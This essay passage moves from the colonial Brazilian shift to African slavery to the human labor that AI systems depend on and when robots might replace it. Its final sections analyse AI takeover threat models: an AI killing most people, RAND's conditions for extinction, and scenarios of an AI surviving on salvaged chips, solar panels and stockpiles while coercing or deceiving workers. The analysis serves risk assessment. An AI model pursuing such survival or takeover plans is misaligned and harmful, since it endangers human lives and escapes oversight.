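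The captives grew wheat and other food, which the settlers sold elsewhere in Brazil. These crops earned much less than sugar, and few farmers could afford to buy enslaved Africans. When captives died, the settlers raided for more. São Paulo's settlers began to buy Africans in significant numbers only around 1700, when captives were becoming harder to find and gold from the new mines of Minas Gerais gave some settlers the money to pay. The gold rush greatly increased the trade as a whole, from about 7,000 Africans a year shipped to Brazil in the second half of the seventeenth century to more than 17,000 a year by the 1740s.

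São Paulo and Bahia both lost large numbers of Indigenous people to disease and were subject to the same laws. The main differences were what their settlers could sell and how cheaply they could seize new captives.

### Why Africans?

The Dutch scholar Herman Nieboer argued in 1900 that slavery tends to develop where land is plentiful, because free people who can get their own land have little reason to work for someone else. Domar's theory about scarce labor is similar. The deaths in the Americas made land more plentiful and workers scarcer, so both theories help explain why colonists used force, but not why they used it on Africans in particular. Planters in Bahia could also raid farther inland for Indigenous captives, as colonists in São Paulo did, and at first many of them did.

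The Brazilian historian Fernando Novais (1979) argued that the slave trade explains why the colonies used African slaves, not the other way around. Profits from capturing Indigenous people stayed in Brazil, while selling Africans there made money for Portuguese merchants and brought the crown taxes. The Portuguese authorities therefore had a financial reason to restrict Indigenous slavery and encourage the African trade.

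In *O Trato dos Viventes* (2000), Luiz Felipe de Alencastro treats Brazil and Angola as one economy, in which Africa supplied workers and Brazil put them to work. Monteiro adds that by the mid-1600s many slaving voyages, perhaps most, left from Salvador or Rio de Janeiro rather than Lisbon. This weakens the claim that the trade existed to enrich Portugal, but it means powerful people in Brazil also had an interest in keeping it going.

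Merchants' profits can explain why Africans were available and why the crown favored their sale, but they explain less well where Africans were taken. If the sellers' interests had been enough, large shipments would have reached the Amazon before the 1750s. Merchants went where buyers could pay, which in the early seventeenth century was the sugar coast.

Disease may also have made Africans more valuable to buyers. Philip Curtin argued in 1968 that people who grew up in tropical Africa had an advantage in the American tropics. Many had already survived smallpox, and they had some protection against malaria and yellow fever. Indigenous Americans had no previous exposure to these diseases, and most Europeans had little protection against malaria or yellow fever.

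The economist Elena Esposito found evidence for the malaria part of this argument in North America. After a more dangerous form of malaria arrived in the late seventeenth century, slavery expanded more in places where the disease could spread easily. Buyers in Louisiana also paid more for people from the most malarial parts of Africa. But her study concerns colonies where landowners mostly chose between Africans and European servants. Planters in sixteenth-century Bahia chose between Africans and Indigenous people, and smallpox and measles probably affected that choice more than malaria did.

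The advantage also depended on place. At Potosí, high in the Andes, Africans fared worse than local workers. Slave ships also brought new infections. Dauril Alden and Joseph Miller (1987) connected outbreaks of smallpox in Brazil with droughts and epidemics in Angola, where many of the captives came from. Planters who bought Africans because Indigenous workers were dying of disease thus helped cause further epidemics among Indigenous people.

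Another common explanation is that Indigenous slaves could escape and survive more easily. In Bahia, they knew the country and might have relatives nearby. Africans arrived in a strange land, but they also escaped in large numbers. Ovando complained about it within a year or so of the first arrivals, and by the seventeenth century planters in Brazil were paying armed men to attack communities of runaways. Planters would probably pay more for Africans because Africans found it harder to escape, but this cannot have been decisive, since São Paulo's settlers kept Indigenous captives for generations.

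Spanish law treated Indigenous people and Africans differently. In 1495 Columbus loaded 500 enslaved Taíno onto ships for Spain, and only 300 survived the voyage, according to the Lowcountry Digital History Initiative's *African Laborers for a New Empire*. The Spanish monarchs soon curtailed this trade and freed many of the captives who had arrived. They regarded Indigenous people as subjects who owed them tribute. Few Europeans raised similar objections to enslaving Africans, and the crown earned money from every license to import them. Banning Indigenous slavery while African slavery stayed legal encouraged colonists to enslave Africans instead.

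The law's effect depended on whether colonists could do without Indigenous slaves. In 1609 the king, who then ruled both Spain and Portugal, declared all Indigenous people in Brazil free. Settlers protested, and in 1611 he again allowed them to enslave people captured in war. The 1570 ban had not stopped mill owners during the sugar boom, and São Paulo's settlers mostly ignored such rules. Legal limits made Indigenous slavery riskier and more expensive, but only planters with enough income to buy enslaved Africans had a good alternative.

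The deaths were therefore one of several conditions that together led Spain and Portugal to enslave Africans. They made Indigenous workers scarce, especially on the coasts, and made any worker who survived local diseases more valuable. Sugar and gold gave some colonists enough money to buy replacements, who came from Africa because the Portuguese already traded in enslaved people there. Without the epidemics, Brazil's planters would probably still have bought some Africans, as Madeira's growers did, but they would have had much less reason to abandon Indigenous slavery altogether.

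### The time and price of substitution

Replacing Indigenous workers took decades even though the trade in Africans already existed.

| Place | When labor became short | When Africans did most of the work | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispaniola | By 1505 | By about 1530, in the sugar mills | 25 years |
| Engenho Sergipe, Bahia | 1562–1563 | Between 1591 and 1638 | 30 to 75 years |
| The Amazon | 1660s | Large imports only after 1755 | Over 90 years |

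The dates for Hispaniola and Bahia are not exact. Ovando complained of a labor shortage in 1505, but it may have begun earlier. Part of the delay at Engenho Sergipe came from its search for additional workers as it expanded. The table leaves out New Spain, where Africans never became the main source of labor.

Spanish colonists had to wait partly because the crown limited who could sell slaves and how many, first through licenses and later through the asientos. A regular supply reached Peru only near the end of the sixteenth century, some sixty years after the conquest. In Brazil the trade was open to nearly any Portuguese subject who could pay for a voyage, so supply could grow more quickly when planters had money.

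A successful sugar planter could easily recover the price of a slave. Schwartz calculated that through much of the seventeenth century, a slave in Bahia produced enough sugar to repay the purchase price in 13 to 16 months. After slave prices rose in the early 1700s, it took about 30 months. These figures can't be compared directly with the price of three to five years' wages in Mexico, because a planter could earn much more from a slave than a free worker earned in wages. But they help explain why sugar planters bought Africans while many other employers did not.

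By the estimates in the SlaveVoyages database, about 1.8 million of the 12.5 million people who boarded the slave ships died before reaching land. On the engenhos, Brazil's sugar estates, mill work during the harvest ran from four in the afternoon until ten the next morning. Observers reported in 1604 that slaves there were going hungry, and in 1606 the crown ordered owners to feed them properly. A law of 1701 required owners either to provide enough food or to give slaves a day each week to grow their own, but many owners did neither. Monteiro finds that owners in Latin America were especially careless about food and clothing while they could keep buying new slaves at attractive prices.

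## Which human workers does AI depend on, and how soon could machines replace them?

Ajeya Cotra guessed in June 2026 that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep them running. She was debating Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robots and self-driving cars, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, published by the magazine Asterisk. Lee did not dispute the figure, but neither of them had counted. Cotra wanted someone to work out what people and robots each do at every step of the chain.

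Developers run AI models in data centers on thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. The GPUs need constant electricity and cooling, and people have to replace the ones that break. If nobody made new chips, many existing ones would keep working for years, but without electricity they would all stop immediately.

### Inside the data center

A data center keeps only a small, specialized staff after the builders leave. These workers maintain the power, cooling and control systems, monitor the servers and swap out equipment, according to Built In's *How to Land a Six-Figure Data Center Job*. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Employment in Data Centers Increased by More Than 60%* (2025) reports that U.S. data centers had 501,000 workers in 2023, up from 306,000 in 2016. Only some of them look after AI chips, because most data centers do ordinary business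 computing.

Large groups of GPUs break down often. In most large training jobs, all the GPUs work in step, so one failure stops the whole job. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. Hardware caused 78 percent of them, and the most common cause was the memory attached to the GPUs. For a job on 100,000 GPUs, the team expected a failure every 18 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one every 30 minutes for a cluster of that size. A model that only answers requests is less fragile, because developers can run many separate copies of it and a broken GPU stops only the copy using it.

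Software already handles many of these failures. Meta's systems detect a faulty server and remove it from the job, and the company can keep spare GPUs ready to take over. But 37 of the interruptions came from numerical errors, including some in which a chip gave wrong results without reporting a fault. Engineers traced these errors to seven servers, and an investigation could take from several hours to several days.

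Taking a server out of a job doesn't repair it. *Leto* (2026) compares two sets of production data on restarts. Restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and 73 percent in a separate study of 256 GPUs. The remaining failures may need a hardware reset, a repair or a new part.

IBM reported that its hardware failed at a rate of 2 to 5 percent a month and that the vendor had to repair many of the failures, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). If 2 percent of a data center's working machines broke each month and nobody fixed them, half would be out of use after nearly three years. At 5 percent, that would take just over a year. The decline could be slower, because a reset might bring some machines back, or faster, because the cooling and power equipment would also be breaking down.

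Repairs can be slow even with people doing them. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips where software recovered most interrupted jobs, but the time needed to repair a broken machine still depended mainly on when an outside company could service its chips.

Network equipment fails much less often than servers do. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that at the Chinese company Alibaba, about 0.06 percent of the links between servers and their nearest switches failed in a month, and about 0.05 percent of those switches had a critical error or crashed. Newer chips are not always more reliable. Nvidia's H100 GPU had memory errors 3.2 times as often as the older A100, possibly because it has more than twice as much memory.

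Owners often retire GPUs that still work, so it is hard to tell how long the chips could last. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) found in *Global Data Center Survey 2026* that some operators now want to replace servers in less than four years. Newer servers do more work and use energy more efficiently, so that figure shows when replacement makes economic sense rather than when chips wear out.

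In the Uptime Institute's survey, run in April and May 2026, more than half of operators had trouble finding qualified applicants. Power problems were the most common cause of outages that had a real effect on operations. Operators trusted AI most for low-risk jobs, such as analyzing sensor data and predicting when equipment will need maintenance, and they expected slightly less from it than they had a year earlier. This software can warn that a pump is about to fail, but a technician still has to replace the pump.

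### From the power station to the mine

Electricity would probably fail first without people. Grid operators match supply to demand from minute to minute, and crews repair lines, replace transformers and maintain power stations. A gas-fired station needs a steady flow of gas through its pipeline. A coal-fired station can usually run for some weeks on its stockpile, and a nuclear reactor for a year or more between refuelings, but both need people to operate them safely. Data centers have backup generators, usually with enough fuel for a few days at most.

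The United States is already short of people for this work. Construction firms need electricians to build data centers, and power companies need many of the same people to supply the centers with electricity. Quayle, Hardin and colleagues, writing for the consulting firm Deloitte, describe the two industries as competing for workers. The Washington think tank CSIS estimates in *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* that if demand is high, the country will have to enlarge its apprenticeship programs by at least 50 percent by 2030. Skilled workers can move to where the jobs are, but if too few arrive in time, expensive equipment sits idle.

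Lee assumes that machines already do most of the routine work in chip factories, or fabs. People still work there because the machines sometimes go wrong, including at night, and repairing them takes very specific knowledge. Fabs also depend on the companies that make their equipment. The most important machines are lithography systems, which use light to print circuits on silicon wafers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced ones, and its engineers help install and service them.

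If the fabs shut down, chips already in use would keep running. Operators would replace broken machines with spares, then lose capacity once the spares ran out. Cotra suggested in her January post on Planned Obsolescence that AI systems could offset some of this loss by making their own code more efficient, or by training smaller versions of themselves so that more copies fit on the same chips. She expected these gains to run out eventually.

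A halt in mining would take even longer to affect AI, since manufacturers hold stocks of many materials. Miners are only a small share of workers, but they have to work on site. Lee argues that if an industry needs what a mine in Chile produces, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines cannot. He says the same of the people who climb telephone poles to replace fiber-optic cables or move through crawl spaces to connect them.

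Transport connects all these places, and it shows that a job can still need people after a machine takes over most of it. A self-driving truck can bring a spare transformer to a substation, but people have to unload the transformer and connect it to the grid.

### How many people is that?

If AI depends on tens of millions of workers, the half-million in U.S. data centers would be a small share of them, less than 2 percent if the total were 30 million, for example. Most of the people AI relies on would work in power, manufacturing, mining, construction and transport.

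The size of the AI population these workers support is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* compares the amount of text AI models process each day with the amount a human worker processes. It estimates that a company like OpenAI has enough hardware for about 7 million "digital workers," with a likely range of 400,000 to around 300 million, and describes the calculation as speculative.

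The number of human workers AI needs depends on which jobs are counted. Clara Collier, who moderated the Asterisk debate, said she found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that directly support AI from the rest of the economy. An engineer at a chip factory clearly counts, but she also depends on the people who grow her food and repair the roads she drives on. Many workers also serve both AI and everyone else. A data center that uses a tenth of a power station's output still needs the station's whole crew, because a tenth of the crew could not run the station.

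Cotra wants to know how many people, machines and power plants it takes to sustain an AI population of millions, and how many people could die without affecting it. She would track how the number of people needed shrinks over time. She thinks it matters a great deal whether AI needs a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. A million people would be the population of a large city, with many kinds of specialists. She worries that an AI that needed only a few thousand or a few hundred people could find enough workers by coercing some and recruiting others who were willing to help.

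These workers' skills matter as well as their number. Cotra asked Lee to imagine an AI population that needed only a thousand unskilled people, who wore cameras and earpieces so that AI systems could tell them what to do. Lee thought something like this could be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do. But he thought it would take far more than a thousand people, and he doubted that they would accept it.

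Lee expects AI to need many human workers because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. Suppose AI depended on 50,000 mines, factories, substations and other sites, and each needed one person on hand day and night. Covering every hour of the week takes about four people on 40-hour weeks, so the sites would need around 200,000 people, even if each person spent only a few minutes a day doing something a robot couldn't. Lee did not settle on a figure, but said the total might be in the millions or even hundreds of millions.

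### Milestones short of self-sufficiency

Machines can make an industry far more productive without being able to run it alone. Cotra gives farming as an example in another post on Planned Obsolescence. Without tractors and other machines, harvests would fall by well over 90 percent, but without people they would fall to zero, because the machines would stand still.

She proposes three milestones for any industry. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines can produce something, however little, without people. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI systems would slow it down more than losing the people would. It reaches "supremacy" when it would produce more without people. Chess has already passed this point, since a human partner makes a computer play worse.

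Cotra applies the milestones separately to AI research and to AI production, which includes the chips, fabs, equipment makers and power plants. She expects AI systems to reach adequacy in research within a couple of years. Parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy one more year after that. She expects that by then AI systems would learn new skills, including operating robots, mining and making semiconductors, from far less data than today's systems need. Reaching the milestones in production would then mostly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control.

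These predictions explain why she thinks self-sufficiency could come soon even though robots can do so little now. They also depend on each step leading quickly to the next, but an AI system could become an excellent researcher years before it could repair an electrical transformer.

### An early list of what AI would need

Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, listed 21 technologies that AI systems would need in order to survive in the physical world without human help. Hiroshi Yamakawa, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, sorted them into five groups:

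- maintaining and copying hardware, including self-repair, spare parts and manufacturing
- obtaining energy and materials
- recognizing objects and sensing the surroundings
- learning and adapting
- communicating and cooperating, including ethical judgment

He then had ChatGPT and Google's Gemini rate how hard each technology would be to achieve, from 1 (months or a few years) to 5 (possibly over a century). They gave separate ratings for AI systems with people nearby to help, with people helping remotely, alone on Earth, and alone in space.

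In four of the five sets of ratings, the task got harder as people did less. The fifth set, from Gemini, reversed that order, with the task easiest for AI systems alone in space. For AI systems alone on Earth, two of the other four sets put many of the technologies a century or more away, and the remaining two put nearly all of them several decades to a century away, apart from self-replication and ethics. Yamakawa concluded that full independence would probably take more than 100 years at the current level of technology, though human help could shorten this considerably.

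Yamakawa himself warned against trusting these ratings too much. They reflect what chatbots a few years ago picked up from their training text, not measurements or engineers' judgments, and Gemini gave opposite answers to the same question. ChatGPT also helped write the list, which is still a useful reminder of how much there is to automate, although an AI population could probably keep its power stations running without every kind of ethical judgment the list includes.

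### Cotra and Lee on when AI could do without people

Cotra gives self-sufficient AI better than even odds of arriving within ten years and thinks it possible within five. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never arrives.

Lee's main evidence is how slowly earlier robots spread. Six years before the debate, he wrote about Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots delivered lunch at a university in Virginia. They worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has since grown a great deal, but most places still don't have its robots. As far as he knows, they needed no major breakthrough, and he suspects that repairs, human support and thin profits slowed their spread. Waymo's self-driving taxis now work, but the company will need years to build enough of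 them and get permission to run them.

These examples may not apply to the companies that make AI. In her January post, Cotra argued that once AI systems could do all the work, AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers would race to automate it. She doubted that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay them by more than a couple of years. Few industries have as much money or as strong a reason to hurry. Her argument is weaker for electricity and mining, where equipment lasts for decades and companies have less freedom to experiment.

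#### Robot hands

Companies already make humanoid robots, but they aren't very useful. Cotra thinks this is mostly because the AI that controls them isn't good enough. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful fairly quickly. Lee doubts that today's hardware is up to the job. A human hand has a very large number of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Collier added the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't yet have the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they can't train robots on it.

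Collier also mentioned a reply to Brooks, that robots may not need to copy people. Self-driving cars make up for their cameras' weaknesses with laser and radar sensors, and a robot hand could likewise use other sensors. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, gives more direct evidence that simple hands can do a lot. Amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, and people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s. In both cases a human mind controlled a crude machine, which supports Cotra's view that control is the bigger problem.

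Lee accepts part of this argument. He said cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned equipment to suit them, for example with bigger knobs. But someone would have to refit the equipment first.

#### Repair costs

Lee worries more about how long robots last. He contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because of a worn elbow motor may not be worth using.

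If each robot breaks down after seven days of work and another robot needs one day to repair it, the fleet spends a seventh of its working time on repairs. If each repair takes seven days, the robots spend all their working time repairing one another and have none left for running power stations or making chips. This estimate leaves out the work of making spare parts.

Binder's calculation looks much better for robots. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks. But this assumes very little maintenance, since repairs costing about $5,000 a week would cancel the savings. Cotra asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate production if everyone agreed that robots' bodies were as good as human ones and output doubled every year. Lee replied that manufacturing costs tend to fall predictably as output grows,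 but that the robots would also have to be easy to repair.

#### Tacit knowledge in chip factories

Lee also asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind the machines and textbooks. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular problem.

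Cotra's first answer was that AI systems could learn much of this while the workers were still there, since companies would have a financial reason to train them on the work. She also answered that a sufficiently intelligent system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error, so an unfamiliar task would cause a delay rather than a disaster.

Lee and Cotra disagreed about how strong the financial reason to automate chip fabs was. Lee pointed out that replacing a fab's workers would save their salaries but might not make the fab much faster. Cotra replied that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, already can't meet AI companies' demand, so opening new fabs would bring bigger profits. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable, but suspected that the hardest part of building them was passing on the Taiwanese workers' expertise.

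Lee's example, in which workers disappear suddenly, may overstate how dependent AI would be after years of training beside them. But that training can't capture everything experienced staff know, because they are unaware of some of it themselves and because a particular repair may be needed only once in ten years. How much an AI would lose if the workers died depends on how far the training had gone.

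#### The last 1 percent of each job

Lee thinks a specialized machine with a human helper will be cheaper than a humanoid robot for most tasks. For example, a robot arm bolted to the factory floor can do 90 percent of a job while a person brings it parts and repairs it. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of many jobs, hire people for the rest and expand production. In that case, people would remain necessary for a long time, even though machines did nearly all the work.

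He bases his warning about the last few percent on self-driving cars. About ten years ago, Waymo's software handled 99 percent of situations correctly, and observers found it very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 percent. A car that meets 1,000 unusual situations a month would make ten mistakes a month at 99 percent, but only about one every ten months at 99.99 percent.

Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over many of these leftover tasks at around the same time. Early computer programs each did one thing, such as arithmetic or chess, but developers later automated coding, essay writing and conversation together by training models on a very broad range of text. She thinks physical work could follow the same pattern. The comparison is weaker for rare physical tasks, because developers could get a huge supply of text from the internet, but nobody has collected a similar record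 of how people repair old pumps.

#### Routes without humanoid robots

Cotra also thinks AI could become self-sufficient without large numbers of humanoid robots. Highly intelligent systems might direct people and robots in laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. She doesn't think anyone can confidently call the chance of this very low. Lee doesn't rule it out, but thinks it might need a different kind of technology that would take decades to develop. For example, engineers can't yet build machines that repair themselves as human cells do. Similarly, he says, airplanes outdo birds in some ways, but nobody knows how to build something that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch.

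Their disagreement about this route reflects a broader one about how quickly a system much more intelligent than any person could invent new technology. Robot sales can't show who is right about that, so progress in robotics will resolve only part of their dispute.

Lee and Cotra would both watch humanoid robots over the next two or three years. Lee would look mainly at how many companies build, what they cost and how easily they can be repaired. Cotra would also track improvements in robot hands and how many steps in making chips and power still need people. Lee would treat fast progress in robotics without many humanoids as a sign that people will remain essential. Cotra would care less about the robots' shape, as long as machines were taking over more of the work.

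### How many robots can factories make?

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, an April 2026 study for the research organization Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots companies made in 2025 and how quickly output had grown since 2022.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
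| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | About 3.5 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | About 2.7 years |

If production of humanoid robots kept doubling at this speed, companies would make about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière call this projection highly speculative. Output is growing from a tiny base, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing, not for useful work.

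Denain and Rivière also considered what would happen if humanoids became useful enough to create enormous demand at the end of 2027. New factories take about 6 to 12 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest components would be precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, powerful movement at a joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and today's suppliers could support only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière thought manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million was plausible. Robots with more complicated hands could need three times as many reducers, or more.

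Whether these production rates are high enough depends on how many people the robots have to replace. If AI needs 30 million workers, and a robot working 120 hours a week replaces three people working 40 hours each, about 10 million robots would be enough. Factories could make them in one to two years at 5 to 10 million a year, or in roughly three to seven years at 1.5 to 3 million a year. Lee thought it would take 10 to 20 years after a good prototype existed to produce 100 million to a billion robots. If 10 million robots were enough, and they could do the work without constantly breaking down, factory capacity alone would not rule out Cotra's forecast.

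People would also have to build the robots that replaced them. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff. They assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion, so smarter AI systems, or robots that help build other robots, could speed it up.

### Robots that build robots

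Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought gave the name "industrial explosion" to what might happen if machines could make more machines without human workers. Today a company that doubles its factories also has to find people to staff them. If factories could build machines to do that work, each round of growth would make the next one larger.

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and his Forethought colleague, the philosopher Will MacAskill, divide the process into three phases. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, who remain essential throughout the phase even if AI makes all the decisions. In the second, robots and factories copy themselves without human labor. In the third, machines build objects with atomic precision. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case that the physical economy could eventually double every week.

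Binder estimated the speed of the second phase from data on what American industries buy from one another. The government's tables for 2017 cover 402 industries and record, for example, how much electricity and ore an aluminum smelter uses. Binder modeled an economy in which robots and chips replaced human labor, then calculated how quickly the whole system could reproduce itself. In his model, physical output doubled about once a year, or in well under two years once he included construction delays. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changed the result, because they were a small part of total output.

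The early years would be slower, since few autonomous robots exist and the machine tools to make them are scarce. In Binder's model, electricity output doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production grows from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. That is faster than Denain and Rivière expect, but Binder assumes that AI can already do any cognitive work a person can and that the problems with robot hardware are solved.

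Because of this starting point, his result doesn't help much in estimating when AI could become self-sufficient. Lee could accept that a fully automated economy would double every year and still think that full automation was fifty years away. Binder doesn't predict when the necessary AI will arrive, and writes that nobody knows whether it will be 2030 or 2050.

Binder answers the objection that some tasks may be hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in twenty, he argues, workers from the other nineteen could move to it. Production could grow twentyfold before the economy ran short of people, and by then engineers would probably have automated the last task as well. This is a good reply to Lee's point about the last 1 percent if people are alive and looking for work. It is much weaker for an AI that had caused mass human death, because many of the workers who could have moved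 to the remaining task would be dead.

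## Would an AI that killed most people also destroy itself?

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, wrote that losing a conflict with a very capable AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead at the same moment. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, replied in 2023 that the AI might lose too, because if everyone died in a society like today's, the AI would lose its power and chip supply and so destroy itself.

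### The argument that killing everyone is suicide

AI Impacts assumes the AI has long-term goals, which it can pursue only if it survives. Without people, it would lose its electricity. Even with electricity, its GPUs would eventually wear out, and AI Impacts expects them to last about five to seven years. Making new ones takes the tacit knowledge of engineers at a few suppliers around the world, and other firms have found this knowledge hard to copy.

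An AI might be clever enough to work all this out, but AI Impacts argues that it couldn't be sure without trying. Good robot hands would help, but most people have good hands and still need years to learn a trade. An AI that killed everyone before practicing would be risking its future on skills it had never used.

If an AI first practiced making chips or running its own power grid, people would probably notice. AI Impacts thinks this would be much easier to detect than whether a superintelligent AI is lying about its goals. An AI could also try to persuade or force specialists to work for it until it had learned their skills. But it would need the cooperation of all the relevant people, who live in many countries, and that is harder than winning over a small group.

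The claim about practice is the weakest part of the argument, because an AI might not have to practice in secret. If companies train AI systems to make chips because it is profitable, as Cotra expects, an AI could gain most of the necessary skills while doing its ordinary job, and few people would see this as a warning. The argument is stronger for rare tasks that nobody has a commercial reason to automate. Cotra also suggests in Planned Obsolescence that an AI attempting a takeover in the near future would be trying to become more self-sufficient, and people could watch for signs of that.

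AI Impacts acknowledges that an AI may not have long-term goals. Its dependence on people would then give it no reason to spare them, but it would also have less reason to seize power and kill them. Some goals, however, could give an AI a reason to kill people without requiring it to survive afterward. For example, if a developer carelessly told a system to minimize future pollution by humans, it could do so by getting rid of people. AI Impacts also points out that some people kill others and then themselves, so a capable agent might do the same.

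### RAND's condition for extinction

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, studied the extinction risk from AI with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Vermeer writes that they concluded it would be very hard for an AI to kill everyone, but not impossible.

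The RAND team concluded that the AI would need four things:

- an objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people to support it

The team included the last condition because people live all over the world and some would survive the first disaster. To kill the rest, the AI would have to keep working after society had begun to collapse. If its power failed in the collapse, it couldn't finish. Vermeer still thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps without intending to.

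This makes extinction less likely, but it does much less to protect most people. Vermeer calculates that if 99.99 percent of humanity died, more than 800,000 people would still be alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But 800,000 is far fewer than the tens of millions of workers Cotra guesses AI needs today. An AI could therefore lose the workers it depended on by killing nearly everyone, even without causing extinction.

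### Could a few robots rebuild what an AI needs?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AI could rebuild from a very small base. He imagines that everyone has died, leaving one AI as intelligent as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip powered by a solar panel and controls two robots. The robots search houses for more chips and panels and build new robots from scrap. Each chip they connect can run another copy of the AI.

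Byrnes argues that nothing in this setup has to break within weeks or months. Solar panels can work for 30 years. He says GPUs can last for decades, especially if the AI keeps them clean and cool, which it would do because it couldn't easily replace them. The first robots could be crude. For about $20,000, students have built remote-controlled robots that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal.

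A critic replied that the power grid would collapse within days and that most generators would fail within weeks or months, too soon for the AI to rebuild anything. But Byrnes had given his AI solar panels so that it wouldn't need the grid. Many home solar systems switch off during a power cut, but he thinks a resourceful engineer could get around this with car batteries and ordinary parts, so his AI could too. The critic then agreed that an AI with its own power could rebuild, though painfully and slowly.

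They also disagreed about how much computing power the AI would need. The critic expected the first very powerful systems to need far more than Byrnes did. A common AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 uses up to about 700 watts, while a typical rooftop panel averages around 70 watts over day and night, so running one chip continuously would take about ten panels and a set of batteries. Ten million salvaged chips could control 10 million robots if each robot needed one chip, but only 1,000 robots if each needed 10,000 chips, and each of those robots would need about 100,000 solar panels. Some people think a self-driving car's computer would be roughly enough to run a robot, which would support Byrnes's view.

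Another objection is that robots built from scrap might be worse than the robots that built them. Their numbers would grow only if each robot made, on average, more than one working copy before wearing out. At 1.2 copies each, 1,000 robots would become about 6,200 after ten generations, while at 0.8 copies each, only about 107 would be left. Byrnes expects growth because he thinks robots could repair one another and engineers can make impressive mechanical hands from widely available parts. His critics think each generation would lose some reliability and precision. No group of robots has yet built working copies of itself from salvaged parts, so nobody has measured how many copies each robot could make.

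Eventually the AI would need new chips. Byrnes argues that today's chip industry is more complicated than it has to be, because companies want cheap chips rather than simple factories. He suggests electron-beam lithography, which draws a chip's pattern with a beam of electrons instead of projecting it with light. Electron-beam machines can make finer patterns than the most advanced light-based machines and are much easier to build, but they are far too slow for mass production. An AI in no hurry could make up for this by filling enormous warehouses with them.

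Lithography is only one step in making chips. The AI would also have to purify silicon, produce special chemicals, and build the tools that add and remove thin layers of material. Byrnes is probably right that the current supply chain makes the minimum needed to produce chips look harder to achieve than it is. But nobody has tried to build a chip industry from salvaged equipment, and this part of his argument depends on the AI having enough working robots and plenty of time.

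### Living on stockpiles

An AI only has to expect that, once people disappear, it can learn to run each part of its supply chain before the stocks run out. Electricity would be the most urgent part.

With people gone, most demand for electricity outside data centers would disappear. If data centers had used 5 percent of a region's power, a 30-day fuel supply could in theory last them 600 days. In practice, power stations can't simply turn down to a twentieth of their normal output, and a sudden fall in demand could shut down the grid. Nuclear reactors normally shut down automatically when they lose their connection to the grid.

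An AI that had prepared could avoid some of these problems by shutting off customers in an orderly way, storing energy, or using a data center connected directly to its own power plant. It would need only one site to keep working, not a national grid. But it would still need robots or people to repair the power plant there.

The stock of chips would last much longer if the AI used only a small part of it. If 1 percent of the existing chips were enough, the working stock would take about 19 years to fall to that level at a failure rate of 2 percent a month, the low end of the range IBM reported for its hardware. At 5 percent a month, it would take about seven and a half years. Unused chips in dry warehouses would probably last longer than these rates suggest, and an AI could also find ways to do more with each chip.

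These estimates make the AI Impacts figure of five to seven years less decisive, because that is how long a heavily used GPU lasts, and an AI could keep going longer by replacing broken GPUs from the stock. AI Impacts makes a stronger case about electricity, because an AI that had not secured its own power would have only hours or days to do so.

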